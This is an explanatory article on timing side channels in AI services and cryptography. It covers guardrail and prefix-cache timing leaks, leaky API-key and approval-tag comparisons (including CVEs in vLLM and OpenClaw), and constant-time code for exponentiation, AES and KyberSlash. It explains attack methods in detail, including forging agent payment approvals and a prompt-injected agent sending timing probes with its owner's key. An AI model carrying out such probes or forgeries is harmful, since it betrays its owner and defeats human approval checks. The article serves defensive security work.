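# Timing side channels in AI guardrail and cryptographic pipelines, and how constant-time implementation closes them

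## How running time reveals secrets, and what constant time means

In computer security, a side channel is information that escapes through how a system behaves, such as its running time or power draw, rather than through its intended output. Most side channels require an attacker close to the machine, but an attacker on another continent can exploit timing, as Pornin notes in *Constant-Time Code* (2025). If a program takes slightly longer for one password or private message than for another, anyone who can time the program learns something about that secret without breaking any encryption or reading the computer's memory. A timing leak is a measurable difference in running time that depends on a secret. Cryptographers have worked on timing leaks since the 1990s and have a standard remedy, constant-time code. Services that run large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents,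 face the same problem in more places, because many of the techniques that make these services fast skip computation in some cases but not others.

### One request through an AI service

Suppose a hospital offers patients an assistant that runs on a commercial language model, and a patient asks it about the side effects of an HIV drug. The hospital's software sends the question to the model's provider with an API key, a long secret string that identifies the hospital's account. The provider first compares the key with its records. A careless comparison takes longer the more of a guessed key is correct.

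The question then reaches an input guardrail, a check that can block, alter or escalate a request before the model receives it. The guardrail is often a model itself, and some providers first run one that needs little compute, then send only the doubtful cases to one that needs more. The verdict should stay hidden, as should how close the request came to a different one. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) breaks the delay of a guarded service into the response times of the prompt filter, the model and the response filter, which must run in sequence, and cites measurements of between 4 and 1,430 milliseconds per turn for different guard models. If a service calls a slow guard model for only some requests, its response times can reveal which ones.

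The prefix cache stores intermediate results for the opening part of a prompt, and the service reuses them when a later prompt begins the same way. The hospital's standing instructions to its assistant might be several thousand words long. If they are in the cache, the model skips processing them and the answer starts sooner. This faster start can reveal that somebody else has recently sent the same opening.

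The model now generates its answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of one. The question and the answer are both secret, and even the answer's length can reveal information. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) describes an earlier attack by Zhang and colleagues that estimates the number of tokens from the total response time and uses it to infer, for instance, which language a translation is in. The pace can also vary under speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses several tokens ahead and the large model accepts or rejects them, so predictable text comes out faster than surprising text.

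An output guardrail checks what the model has written, and its verdict is again the secret. Finally, the answer travels back as an encrypted stream, often in packets of one or a few tokens each. Encryption hides the words but not when each packet leaves or how large it is, and a packet's size is the size of the text inside plus a constant.

### Four observers

How much of this an attacker can exploit depends on their access to the system. A customer of the provider with a valid account and a clock can time their own requests, choose what to send and when, and repeat a measurement until they reach a rate limit. Timing probes can also come from a customer who intends no harm. Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Isonomy*, point out that text on an untrusted web page can induce an AI agent to send such probes with its owner's key while it handles the owner's private data.

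A client mostly learns about its own requests from response times. Sun and Xiao sent either a very long prompt or a 64-token prompt to the Anthropic, OpenAI and Gemini services, then tried to tell from timing which one they had sent. The delay before that request's first output token identified the prompt nearly every time on Anthropic and Gemini and about 90% of the time on OpenAI. Unrelated requests sent just afterward showed no timing difference beyond measurement noise. On services of that size, customers therefore seem unable to detect each other's workloads, although Sun and Xiao note that one request does measurably affect the timing of others in laboratory deployments.

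An internet provider, a government or the owner of a café's Wi-Fi sits on the network path instead, where it can record the size and arrival time of every packet but cannot decrypt any. This observer sends nothing, so it leaves no trace at the service. It targets other people's conversations, including the patient's.

Another program on the same machine can observe much finer detail because it shares the processor's caches, the small fast memories that hold recently used data. Data loads faster from a cache than from outside it, so a program can time its own memory accesses to work out which parts of the cache another program has just used. Weiss, Konstantinov and colleagues (2026), in *Detokenization Leaks*, used these memory timings, rather than the model's response time, to attack language models that people run on their own computers. A model outputs each token as a number, and ordinary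 software on the processor looks up the text in a table, where different tokens have different addresses. The attacking program, which needs no special privileges but must run on the same processor core, first monitors the shared library code to learn when a lookup is happening. Around that moment it fills a small cache with its own data, lets the lookup run, and times how long it takes to read the data back. Slow reads show where the lookup displaced that data. Many tokens produce similar patterns of slow reads, so Weiss and colleagues grouped them and trained a language model to turn the sequence of groups into plausible text.

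Someone with physical access can measure the hardware directly instead of relying on software. In *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026) held a magnetic probe against the underside of a Raspberry Pi 5, a computer the size of a bank card, while it ran a small Llama model. A classifier trained on labelled recordings identified with 97.2% accuracy which of 50 health- and privacy-related words the model was producing. The laboratory set-up made this somewhat easier, because the processor ran at a fixed speed and the board signalled where to cut each recording.

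Software projects do not promise protection against all of these attackers. OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, issues no formal vulnerability notices for side channels that require the attacker to be on the same machine or have physical access, as Brumley (2026) recounts in *SoK*, a survey of what "constant time" has meant over the years. OpenSSL's maintainers acknowledge that all side channels matter, but they limit the notices because each one creates a good deal of work for the project and everyone downstream of it.

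Timing overlaps with other side channels, and closing one can leave others open. The most closely related channel is packet size. McDonald and Bar Or tested whether encrypted traffic reveals that a user has asked about the legality of money laundering. They compared classifiers that saw only packet sizes, only the intervals between packets, or both. For most of the 28 models, sizes alone were enough. For GPT-4.1 nano on Microsoft's service, the score was 91.0% from sizes and 84.0% from times, where 100% is perfect. Speculative decoding makes size and timing hard to separate, because the number of guessed tokens that the large model accepts affects both how much text a packet holds and when it leaves. For that reason, *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a survey, classes the leak as traffic analysis in which timing may play a part.

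Constant running time does not prevent leaks through power draw or electromagnetic emissions. The signal that Alhalawani and colleagues picked up comes from the last large multiplication before each token, which applies the same operations to the same memory layout every time. Such a computation can take equally long for two different words and still radiate differently, because the numbers it processes differ. Power draw can also affect running time. *Hertzbleed Attack* found that modern processors adjust their clock speed according to how much power they are drawing, so an attacker can remotely measure a difference in power as a difference in duration.

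### Where the problem comes from, and what "constant time" means

*Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems* (Kocher, 1996) began the field. In Diffie-Hellman and RSA, two methods of public-key cryptography, the owner of a secret number x repeatedly computes yˣ mod n, the remainder when y to the power x is divided by n, for values of y and n that an eavesdropper can learn. A simple program works through x one binary digit at a time, with an extra multiplication whenever the digit is 1. The total time reveals more than the number of 1s, because each multiplication takes a slightly different time for different inputs. An attacker who has found the first few digits can replay the program up to that point and calculate, for each y, how long the next multiplication would take if it happened. Subtracting these predicted times from the measured totals leaves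 them less spread out if the guess about the next digit is right, and more spread out if it is wrong. A wrong guess also ruins every later prediction, so the attacker notices and goes back. Kocher tried this on a 120-MHz Pentium, with 250 timings for each comparison, and identified the correct candidate in 2,168 of 2,450 trials.

Pornin defines constant-time code as software whose timing reveals nothing about a secret, even statistically. The name comes from the obvious defense of making every operation take the same time, but Pornin calls it "technically incorrect". Constant-time code can take longer to encrypt a long file than a short one, which is harmless if the file's length is public. Equal running times also don't guarantee safety, since a routine could take the same time on every run and still read from memory addresses that depend on the key, which a program on the same machine could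 exploit. Pornin rejects the alternative "isochronous" because its Greek roots also mean "constant-time". He suggests "achronognostic", roughly "no knowledge in time", though he has little hope that anyone will adopt it.

His definition states a goal. In practice, programmers follow rules that no branch, memory address or variable-duration instruction may depend on a secret. Code that obeys these rules usually reaches the goal, but not always, and *Systematic Timing Leakage Analysis of NIST PQDSS Candidates* (2025) warns that real hardware has more sources of leakage than the usual rules cover.

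A different approach, response-time equalisation, lets the running time vary but releases each answer at a moment that does not depend on the secret. *Predictive black-box mitigation of timing channels* (Askarov, Zhang and Myers, 2010) wraps a program in a "mitigator" that delays its outputs to bound how much information their timing can leak, which somewhat reduces performance. Sun and Xiao apply the idea to the prefix cache. When a request reuses work done for another user, the service holds back the first token until about when it would have been ready without that reuse.

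The choice between equalisation and constant-time code depends on the observer. Equalisation suits a client timing its own requests, who sees only the moment of release. It does little against a program on the same machine, which can monitor memory accesses while the system holds back the answer. Kocher had already warned that when a timer delays a result, the system's responsiveness or power consumption may change detectably once the real work ends. *Robust and Efficient Elimination of Cache and Timing Side Channels* (2015) found that a simple loop that checks the clock until the target time also leaks a little, because it cannot stop at exactly the right instant. Constant-time code avoids these problems by removing the variation at its source, which is practical for a key comparison or a cipher. It is impractical for a whole language-model answer, because every reply would have to take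 as long as the longest one, so equalisation is the only realistic option for much of an AI service.

### How much a measurement gives away

To compare leaks, it helps to have a number for how much an observer gains. Suppose a request belongs to case A or case B with equal probability; A might be "the guardrail escalated it" and B "the guardrail did not". The observer picks a set S of response times for which to guess A. If a response in case A falls into S with probability P(S), and one in case B with probability Q(S), the guess is right with probability

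½P(S) + ½(1 − Q(S)) = (1 + P(S) − Q(S))/2.

The largest value of P(S) − Q(S) over all choices of S is the total variation distance between the two distributions of response times, usually written ε. No analysis of a single response time can therefore be right with probability greater than (1 + ε)/2. This ε is the observer's advantage, which ranges from 0, where the observer can only guess, to 1, where the observer is always right. If 90% of escalated requests take longer than 200 milliseconds and only 20% of the others do, then guessing "escalated" above 200 milliseconds is right 85% of the time, an advantage of 0.7. For cache hits, Sun and Xiao measured advantages of up to 0.98 on an unprotected system.

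The definition covers any difference between the distributions, even when their averages are equal. It assumes that the two cases are equally likely, which matters when the observer is looking for something rare. If an observer with an advantage of 0.9 errs 5% of the time in each direction and is looking for one conversation in 10,000, they will raise about 500 false alarms for each correct one.

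A small advantage per request is no guarantee of safety either, because the observer can usually measure again. For probes that do not disturb one another, the joint advantage is at most the sum of the individual bounds, so ten probes at 0.01 each give at most 0.1. To see how many measurements a given leak requires, take the simplest attack: collect n response times in each of two cases and compare the averages. Let Δ be the true difference between the averages and σ the standard deviation of a single measurement, that is, the noise. The difference between the two measured averages then has a standard error of σ√(2/n). The observer sets a threshold halfway, at Δ/2, and wants to be wrong at most 5% of the time in either direction. For that, Δ/2 has to be at least 1.645 standard errors, since 5% of a normal distribution lies further out than that on one side. Solving for n gives

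n ≈ 2 × (1.645 + 1.645)² × (σ/Δ)² ≈ 21.6 (σ/Δ)² per case.

Medical researchers plan trials with the same formula, and *Statistical primer* gives it in its two-sided form.

Because the ratio of noise to signal is squared, the number of measurements needed varies enormously. If a key comparison takes 100 nanoseconds longer for one guess than for another, and the network adds 1 millisecond of noise, the noise is 10,000 times the signal. The observer then needs about 2.2 billion measurements per case, which would take about fifty days for both cases at a thousand requests per second. If a guardrail instead adds 100 milliseconds to some requests, and the noise is 50 milliseconds, the formula gives 5.4, so six measurements per case are enough. The normal approximation is rough with so few measurements, but the order of magnitude is right. A single measurement gives an advantage of about 0.68 in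 the guardrail example if the noise is normal, compared with 0.00004 for the key comparison.

The 2.2 billion is not a safety margin, because network delays do not follow a bell curve and an attacker can do better than compare averages. More importantly, the attacker can often avoid the noise. Van Goethem, Pöpper and colleagues, in *Timeless Timing Attacks* (2020), put two requests into a single network packet, so that both arrived together with the same network delays, and then looked only at which response the server sent first. They could detect a difference of 100 nanoseconds with about 40,000 pairs of requests. The formula above gives roughly that number if the noise shrinks from a millisecond to about 4 microseconds.

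That method requires a server that processes two requests at once. *Time and Time Again* (Vanderlinden, Van Goethem and Vanhoef, 2026) avoids this requirement by using the timestamps that many servers attach to each packet. The server stamps its acknowledgement of a request and later stamps its response, so the gap between the stamps measures processing time by the server's own clock and excludes network delay. This took between a fifth and a fiftieth as many requests as timing the round trip. The paper reports that 88% of the internet-facing web servers examined were potentially susceptible.

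The same square law applies to adding a random delay, the defence most people think of first. In Kocher's example, an attack succeeds with 1,000 measurements when the timing has a standard deviation of 10 milliseconds. Adding a random delay with a standard deviation of one second raises that number to about 10 million. The average delay would have to be several seconds to vary that much, and Kocher did not consider even a factor of 10 million adequate by the usual standards of cryptography.

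## Checking API keys and approval tokens

The hospital's request begins with a key check, and the most natural way to write that check leaks the key. To compare two strings, a program normally goes through them from left to right and stops at the first difference, since nothing after it can change the answer. In Python, the comparison looks like this:

```python
def leaky_equal(guess, key):
    if len(guess) != len(key):
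        return False
    for g, k in zip(guess, key):
        if g != k:
            return False        # stops at the first wrong character
    return True
```

The loop runs once if the first character is wrong, and four times if the first three are right and the fourth is wrong, so the server takes slightly longer to reject a guess that starts with more correct characters. Programmers rarely write this loop themselves, because the language runs it when they compare strings with `==`, or with `!==` as in the JavaScript key check that Chosen Plaintext uses to illustrate the mistake.

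### From 16³² guesses to 512

Suppose the key has 32 hexadecimal characters, each one of 16 symbols (0 to 9 and a to f). There are 16³² possible keys, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. An attacker trying a billion keys a second would need about 10²² years to try them all.

With timing, the attacker can work on one position at a time. They send 16 guesses that differ only in the first character, with zeros in the other 31 places, and keep the one that the server takes longest to reject. Then they do the same for each later character. This takes at most 16 × 32 = 512 different guesses. The last character can be found without timing, because the right one opens the account. If the attacker picks a wrong character, all 16 guesses for the next position take equally long, so they know to go back.

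Each of the 512 guesses needs many measurements, however, because the timing difference is tiny. Kettle's *Listen to the whispers* puts it at about 5 nanoseconds per character and suggests it would be hard to exploit. With a millisecond of network noise, the attacker would need about 860 billion measurements per guess, by the sample-size rule in the previous section. At a thousand requests a second, recovering the whole key would take around 14,000 years. The attack is realistic only if the attacker can remove most of the noise.

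Many libraries also compare several characters at once, which makes the attack harder. If the processor checks 16 characters in one step, the time doesn't change until the attacker has the whole first half of the key right, and there are 16¹⁶ possible first halves, about 18 billion billion. But a programmer who writes `==` usually doesn't know which method the library uses on a given processor, so they can't rely on this for protection. The attack has worked on simpler devices. According to X41 D-Sec, attackers have used the timing of memcmp, C's standard function for comparing two stretches of memory, against light bulbs and the Xbox 360 games console. Red Hat Research Quarterly describes serious attacks of the same kind on several implementations of post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers.

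### The flaws in vLLM and OpenClaw

vLLM is open-source software for running language models on one's own servers. In October 2025 its maintainers disclosed a timing flaw in the check of API keys, CVE-2025-59425. (A CVE number identifies a publicly known vulnerability.) MITRE's *vLLM vulnerable to timing attack at bearer auth* (2025) describes a string comparison that takes longer the more characters of the key are correct, which could let an attacker find the key one character at a time. Version 0.11.0 fixed it.

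That description fits poorly with at least one version of the code from before the repair. That version of vLLM kept the valid keys in a Python set and tested whether the supplied key was in it. To do this, Python computes a short number, called a hash, from the supplied key and looks in the place in memory where a string with that hash would be. It compares characters only if the full hashes match, which almost never happens for a wrong key. Python also mixes a new random secret into its string hashes each time a program starts, so an attacker can't predict where Python will look for a guess. The test isn't guaranteed to run in constant time, so replacing it was sensible, but an attacker could hardly have used it to confirm a key one character at a time.

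OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent that people run on their own machines. Other programs can trigger it through hooks, which are web addresses that accept a message if it comes with the right token. OpenClaw checked that token with an ordinary string comparison, a flaw (CVE-2026-28464) that its maintainers fixed in version 2026.2.12. According to their advisory, reproduced in GitLab's *CVE-2026-28464* (2026), an attack typically requires a hook open to an untrusted network and a large number of requests, and "real-world latency and jitter can make reliable measurement difficult". One version later, the maintainers fixed a second flaw, which OSV's *CVE-2026-28475* (2026) describes in nearly the same way.

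A third flaw, CVE-2026-41407, could reveal only the length of a secret. OpenClaw already had a safe comparison function, but several parts of the program still compared the lengths first and returned early if they differed. According to Corgea's *OpenClaw*, this did not by itself give anyone access, and version 2026.4.2 fixed it by using the safe function everywhere. Revealing the length matters little for a machine-generated key whose format is public, but it matters more for a secret that a person chose, because an attacker who learns that it has eight characters can skip all longer guesses.

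### The repair

A safe comparison looks at every character and decides only at the end:

```python
def safe_equal(a, b):           # a and b: bytes of equal length
    diff = 0
    for x, y in zip(a, b):
        diff |= x ^ y
    return diff == 0
```

The `^` operator (XOR) compares two bytes bit by bit and gives 0 only if they are identical. The `|=` operator (OR) adds any differing bits to `diff` and never removes them. One wrong character therefore leaves `diff` above zero, and the loop runs the same number of times wherever that character is. Programmers should still call a library function, such as `secrets.compare_digest` in Python or `crypto.timingSafeEqual` in Node.js, partly because a compiler can turn a hand-written loop back into one that stops early.

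This loop needs two inputs of equal length, and `timingSafeEqual` raises an error without them, which tempts programmers to put a length check in front. The way round this, which Kavanagh recommends for Node.js, is to hash both values first and compare the hashes. A cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256 turns an input of any length into 32 bytes, so the comparison always covers 32 bytes. The repaired check in vLLM works this way. In condensed form:

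```python
stored = [sha256(k).digest() for k in keys]    # once, at start-up

def valid(supplied):
    h = sha256(supplied).digest()
    match = False
    for s in stored:
        match |= compare_digest(h, s)
    return match
```

The time to hash the supplied key depends on its length, which the attacker already knows. The loop checks every stored key even after finding a match, so the response time doesn't reveal which one matched. Hashing also helps if the comparison still leaks timing information, because changing one character of a guess changes the entire hash unpredictably, so the attacker can't improve the guess step by step. They might still learn the first few bytes of the stored hash and test likely passwords against them offline, which endangers weak passwords but not long random keys.

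### Approvals for tool calls

The same rule applies to message authentication codes (MACs), short tags that show a message is genuine. Suppose an AI agent needs a person's approval before it makes a payment. When the person agrees, an approval service uses a secret key to compute a tag over the call's tool, recipient, amount and expiry time. The payment service, which holds the same key, recomputes the tag and pays only if the two tags match.

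An attacker can write a call for an unapproved payment but doesn't know its tag. If the payment service compares tags byte by byte and stops at the first wrong byte, its response time reveals how many of the first bytes are right. For a 32-byte tag, the attacker then needs at most 256 × 32 = 8,192 different guesses instead of 2²⁵⁶. This gives them a valid approval for a payment of their choice, even though they never learn the secret key. Programmers can easily miss this because genuine tags travel with their messages and don't look like secrets. But the tag that the service computes for a forged message is secret, so the comparison must not leak it.

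Such an attacker may also be much closer to the service that checks approvals than someone on the internet, because an agent following malicious instructions from a web page often runs on the same machine or internal network. In earlier work cited by Van Goethem and colleagues, researchers could distinguish timing differences of 100 nanoseconds over a local network, compared with 20 microseconds over the internet. As a further safeguard, each call can include a single-use number that the payment service issues and cancels after one failed attempt. Each guess is then checked against a different tag, so the attacker can't combine measurements from multiple guesses.

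A safe comparison doesn't help if the time needed to compute the tag depends on a secret. Vanderlinden and colleagues found such a leak in the Embedded Linux Library, an open-source library from Intel. For some encrypted messages, the last decrypted byte determined how much data went into the MAC, so an attacker could learn something about that byte by timing the error message.

### Looking up a key

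A service with many thousands of customers looks up a supplied key in a database rather than comparing it with each stored key. The database usually keeps keys in sorted order and finds an entry through a series of comparisons, each of which may stop at the first difference. The lookup time can depend on which stored keys resemble the guess and whether that part of the database is already in memory. A successful lookup also tends to trigger further work, such as loading the customer's account. In 2014, *Time Trial* included database queries among its scenarios for remote timing attacks. A dictionary in a program's memory can also leak information if its hash function uses no secret value, because an attacker can then work out where each guess will land and use timing to tell whether that place is occupied.

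One solution is to look up the SHA-256 hash of the key instead of the key itself. Another is to split the key into a public identifier and a secret part, find the record by the identifier, and compare hashes of the secret part in constant time. If no record matches the identifier, the service should do an equivalent comparison against a dummy value. *CWE-208*, a list of timing flaws from CIRCL, Luxembourg's incident-response centre, describes a failed defence in FastAPI Api Key, a Python library for managing API keys. The library added a random delay only when a check failed, so the delay itself helped attackers tell valid keys from invalid ones. It now delays every response, which removes the difference the delay created but only makes any underlying difference harder to measure.

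### How serious are these flaws?

Vulnerability databases rate flaws from 0 to 10 with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which combines how hard an attack is with how much damage it does. OpenClaw's two token flaws have almost identical descriptions, yet their scores range from low to critical. All scores in the table use CVSS version 3.1. The table also includes another entry for the first flaw, OSV's *CVE-2026-28464* (2026).

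| Flaw | Listed by | Difficulty of attack | Assumed damage | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-28464 | GitLab | low | high to confidentiality, integrity and availability | 9.8 |
| CVE-2026-28464 | OSV | low | high to confidentiality | 7.5 |
| CVE-2026-28464 | CIRCL | high | high to confidentiality | 5.9 |
| CVE-2026-28475 | OSV | high | low to confidentiality | 3.7 |

The scores differ over how difficult the attack is and how much a successful attacker gains. The two highest scores rate the difficulty as low, but the attack needs a very large number of precise measurements. The lowest score is also hard to defend, since a successful attacker obtains the entire token. Of the four, 5.9 fits the descriptions best, although it does not account for the token holder's ability to make the agent act.

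The score also depends on the version of the scoring system. VulnCheck, the security company that gave the 5.9, scored the same flaw 8.2 under version 4.0. For the length leak, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-41407* (2026) lists 3.7 under the older system and 6.3 under the newer one. vLLM's flaw scores 7.5, again assuming low difficulty. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-59425* rates it "Important" because a remote attacker needs no account and could get past authentication. That is a reason to take a successful attack seriously, but it doesn't show how many requests one would take. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation of the vLLM flaw or the first OpenClaw flaw when it assessed them.

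Published experiments suggest that a difference of 5 nanoseconds is still too small to detect over the internet. The smallest difference that Kettle exploited on live websites was 200 microseconds, which is 40,000 times as large. Vanderlinden and colleagues reliably detected 750 nanoseconds, but only with fine-grained timestamps that almost no public servers use. Under the square law, the concurrent-request method of Van Goethem and colleagues would need 400 times as many pairs of requests to detect 5 nanoseconds as to detect 100. That is 16 million pairs per guess and about 8 billion for the whole key, which would take roughly three months of uninterrupted failed logins at a thousand pairs a second.

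Even this estimate assumes that the remaining noise averages out at such a small scale. Kettle found that servers tend to answer the two requests in the order they decrypt them, and this bias can hide a small delay. Server load also adds noise. *Queuing for Secrets* (2026) tries to overcome this noise by modelling how a busy server divides its time among requests.

OpenClaw's maintainers were therefore right that the attack is difficult, but network jitter is becoming less of an obstacle to it. Kettle's previous record was 30,000 microseconds, 150 times his current one. Limits on requests per IP address don't rule out the attack either. Vanderlinden and colleagues timed a server in Spain from France, Poland and Finland at once, and the combined measurements worked as well as those from a single place.

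Operators should still prioritize other flaws over timing leaks. OSV's *CVE-2026-48746* (2026) describes a way to bypass vLLM's API key check without measuring timing. The flaw has a severity score of 9.1 and affected versions from 0.3.0 until 0.22.0, including those that already had the constant-time comparison.

The main reason to make the repair is that it takes only a few lines of code and adds almost no delay. Hashing and comparing a key takes around a microsecond, while the service takes hundreds of milliseconds or more to answer. Without the repair, the key's safety depends on how the library compares strings, how noisy the server's timing is and how close an attacker can get to the server, and the programmer who writes the check controls none of these.

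## Writing cryptographic operations in constant time

Comparing a key or a tag takes one short loop, but an AI service must also calculate with secrets that often stay in use for months or years. When the hospital's software connects, the provider's server uses a private key to prove its identity, and anyone who obtained that key could impersonate the provider. The provider may use other private keys to sign approvals, or to sign model files so that its machines load only genuine ones. Some processors hold a key for attestation, a signed statement of which software is running. If the provider encrypts its model weights, it needs a key to decrypt them whenever a machine loads the model.

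Many cryptographic operations involve no secret. Verifying the signature on a published model file, for example, uses only the file, the signature and a public key. An attacker may already have all three and would learn nothing new from the running time, so the programmer can use the fastest code available. Signing, decrypting and agreeing on keys need constant-time code because they use secrets.

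### Three rules

In detail, the three rules of constant-time code are:

- No branch depends on a secret. This covers `if` statements, loops that stop early and the number of times a loop runs.
- No memory address depends on a secret. Code must not use a secret to pick an entry from a table, for example.
- No instruction that takes longer for some values than for others receives a secret. Division is the most common offender.

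Everything the program computes from a secret is also secret, until the result is something it would publish anyway, such as a finished signature. Intel's *Guidelines for Mitigating Timing Side Channels Against Cryptographic Implementations* set out much the same rules and warn programmers not to overlook "utility" functions, which handle secrets but don't look like cryptography.

The exponentiation that Kocher attacked shows how to remove a branch. To compute aᵇ mod n for a secret exponent b, the simple program starts with c = 1. At each binary digit of b, from left to right, it squares c, and if the digit is 1 it also multiplies c by a. With a = 3, n = 101 and b = 11, which is 1011 in binary, the steps are:

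| Digit of b | Square c | Multiply by 3 | New c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 × 1 = 1 | 1 × 3 = 3 | 3 |
| 0 | 3 × 3 = 9 | skipped | 9 |
| 1 | 9 × 9 = 81 | 81 × 3 = 243, remainder 41 | 41 |
| 1 | 41 × 41 = 1,681, remainder 65 | 65 × 3 = 195, remainder 94 | 94 |

The program has carried out the sequence square, multiply, square, square, multiply, square, multiply. An observer who can follow this sequence, perhaps by monitoring the processor's cache from another program, can recover the exponent, because a square followed by a multiplication means 1 and a square alone means 0.

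The safe version always does the multiplication and then keeps or discards the result:

```python
def power(a, bits, n):            # bits of the exponent, leftmost first
    c = 1
    for bit in bits:
        s = c * c % n             # the result if the bit is 0
        m = s * a % n             # the result if the bit is 1
        mask = -bit               # 0: all zeros; 1: all ones
        c = s ^ (mask & (s ^ m))
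    return c
```

Computers store −1 as a row of ones, so `-bit` gives a mask of all ones when the bit is 1 and all zeros when it is 0. The `&` operator (AND) keeps the digits of `s ^ m` where the mask has ones and clears the rest. At the second digit of the example, s is 9, m is 27 and `s ^ m` is 18. The bit is 0, so the mask clears the 18 and c becomes 9. If the bit were 1, the mask would keep the 18 and c would become 9 ^ 18, which is 27. The processor performs the same operations in both cases.

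This code shows only the pattern. Python's integers take longer to multiply as they grow, and `%` is a division, so a real library uses fixed-width integers and constant-time arithmetic. It also pads the exponent with zeros to a public length, since the number of rounds would otherwise reveal its length. Compilers can turn the mask back into a branch, which requires separate remedies.

The leaky version needs 1.5 multiplications per digit on average, counting squarings, and the masked version always needs 2. Intel describes a variant that needs 3, because it uses one to calculate the factor (a or 1) to multiply by.

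### Reading the whole table

Libraries recover the lost speed by processing several digits at a time. With two digits per step, the program first stores a⁰, a¹, a² and a³ in a table, which in the example holds 1, 3, 9 and 27. It then splits the exponent 1011 into 10 and 11. For the first pair, it squares c twice and multiplies by entry 2, which gives 9. For the second pair, it squares twice more, which gives 97, and multiplies by entry 3, which again gives 94. For a 2,048-digit exponent and five digits per step, this takes about 2,500 multiplications, including those that fill the table, compared with 4,096 for the masked version and an average of 3,072 for the leaky one.

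The sequence of squares and multiplications no longer depends on the exponent, but the choice of table entry does. A program on the same machine that finds out which entry was read learns five digits at once. The remedy is to read every entry, in the same order, and keep the right one with a mask:

```python
def lookup(table, wanted):
    result = 0
    for i, entry in enumerate(table):
        mask = -int(i == wanted)  # all ones for one entry only
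        result |= mask & entry
    return result
```

For entry 2 of the example table, the four rounds contribute 0, 0, 9 and 0. With 32 stored powers of 2,048 bits each, every lookup reads 8 kilobytes instead of 256 bytes. This still takes little time compared with the multiplications it saves.

The same method, reading the whole table for each lookup, protects the cipher AES, though with relatively more overhead. AES repeatedly replaces one byte with another from a public table of 256 bytes. Processors load memory in blocks called cache lines, usually 64 bytes long, and according to Intel the table spans four of them on most processors. A spy program that sees which line the cipher reads learns 2 bits about part of the key. If it can also see which group of four bytes the cipher reads within that line, it learns 6 bits. A programmer can avoid reading the whole table by calculating the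 replacement directly or keeping the table in the processor's registers. Most server processors now have built-in AES instructions that need no table in memory.

### KyberSlash

ML-KEM, originally called Kyber, is a post-quantum method for agreeing on a secret key. Programmers had written its official reference code without secret-dependent branches or addresses, as Bernstein, Bhargavan and colleagues recount in *KyberSlash* (2025), but had overlooked a division. When the recipient decrypts a message, the program turns each of 256 secret numbers t, between 0 and 3,328, into one bit:

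t = (((t << 1) + 1664) / 3329) & 1

This doubles t, adds 1,664, divides by 3,329 and takes the last binary digit of the quotient. The result is 1 if t is near the middle of the range and 0 if it is near either end.

Division takes longer for some numbers than for others. A compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, can replace a division by a fixed number with a faster multiplication. The programmers could reasonably expect this replacement, but it depends on the processor and the compiler settings. According to the project's FAQ, also titled *KyberSlash*, the compiler gcc produces a multiplication on Intel and AMD processors when it optimizes for speed and a division when it optimizes for size. On RISC-V processors it produces a division either way.

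Bernstein and colleagues attacked the code on a Raspberry Pi 2, where division takes 20 processor cycles longer once t reaches 833. They sent the recipient a ciphertext constructed so that one of the 256 numbers is 208 − 72s, where s is one coefficient of the secret key, a whole number from −3 to 3. If s is 2 or less, the result is between 64 and 424, and the division is fast. If s is 3, the result is −8, which wraps round to 3,321, and the division is slow. A slow decryption therefore means s is 3. Replacing 72 with 107 separates 2 and 3 from the smaller values, and similar ciphertexts distinguish the remaining values. The time taken by the other 255 divisions does not obviously depend on the key. After filtering out noise, they recovered all 512 coefficients in all ten runs, which each took two to four hours.

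Another division, KyberSlash2, shows how easily a programmer can mistake a secret for public data. It occurs during encryption, when the ciphertext is compressed. This is harmless for the sender, who is about to send the ciphertext over the network anyway. But the recipient runs the same step, because it checks that an incoming ciphertext is genuine by decrypting it, encrypting the message again and comparing the results. An attacker can craft a ciphertext that decrypts to one of two messages depending on a coefficient of the key. Re-encrypting the two messages produces completely different ciphertexts with different division times, so the total time reveals the coefficient. Bernstein and colleagues had themselves labelled these ciphertexts public while checking an implementation with formal methods, so the check at first missed the flaw.

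This second leak was easier to exploit. On a small Arm microcontroller, the attack took 6,144 ciphertexts and four minutes when the device counted its own cycles. When a separate device did the timing, it took four times as many decryptions and about 20 minutes. Timing on a phone processor was much noisier, and the one successful attack there took nearly 37 million decryptions. None of these demonstrations targeted the kind of server processor that a large AI service uses, where the usual speed settings would remove the division, so the danger is greater for models that run on small devices.

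### The same mistake in signatures

ML-DSA, a related method for digital signatures, also involves divisions. Its Decompose step splits a number into a multiple of a fixed divisor and a remainder. In RustCrypto, a collection of cryptographic libraries for the Rust language, this step used an ordinary division on values derived from the signing key. RustSec, which publishes security advisories for Rust, rates the flaw (CVE-2026-22705) 6.4 out of 10 and the difficulty of an attack as high. According to its advisory, which describes no working attack, precise measurements could reveal information about the key. NVD's *CVE-2026-22705 Detail* lists 0.1.0-rc.2 as the fixed version, but GCVE lists 0.1.0-rc.3, so the later version is the safer minimum.

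The repair uses Barrett reduction, which replaces division by a fixed number with multiplication by its reciprocal. Trail of Bits' *How we avoided side-channels in our new post-quantum Go cryptography libraries* (2025) explains the method for the same step. One of the divisors in ML-DSA is 190,464. The programmer calculates 2⁶⁴/190,464, about 96.9 trillion, in advance. To divide 1,000,000, the program multiplies it by this number and drops the last 64 binary digits, which divides by 2⁶⁴ and leaves 5. The remainder is 1,000,000 − 5 × 190,464 = 47,680. Rounding can make the quotient slightly too small, so the program then subtracts the divisor twice more, using a mask to keep each result only if the subtraction was needed.

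A security consultancy published an AI-generated version of Decompose that contained divisions and secret-dependent branches. A second AI-generated version replaced the branches with masks but still used division, so removing the visible `if` statements was not enough to make the code constant-time.

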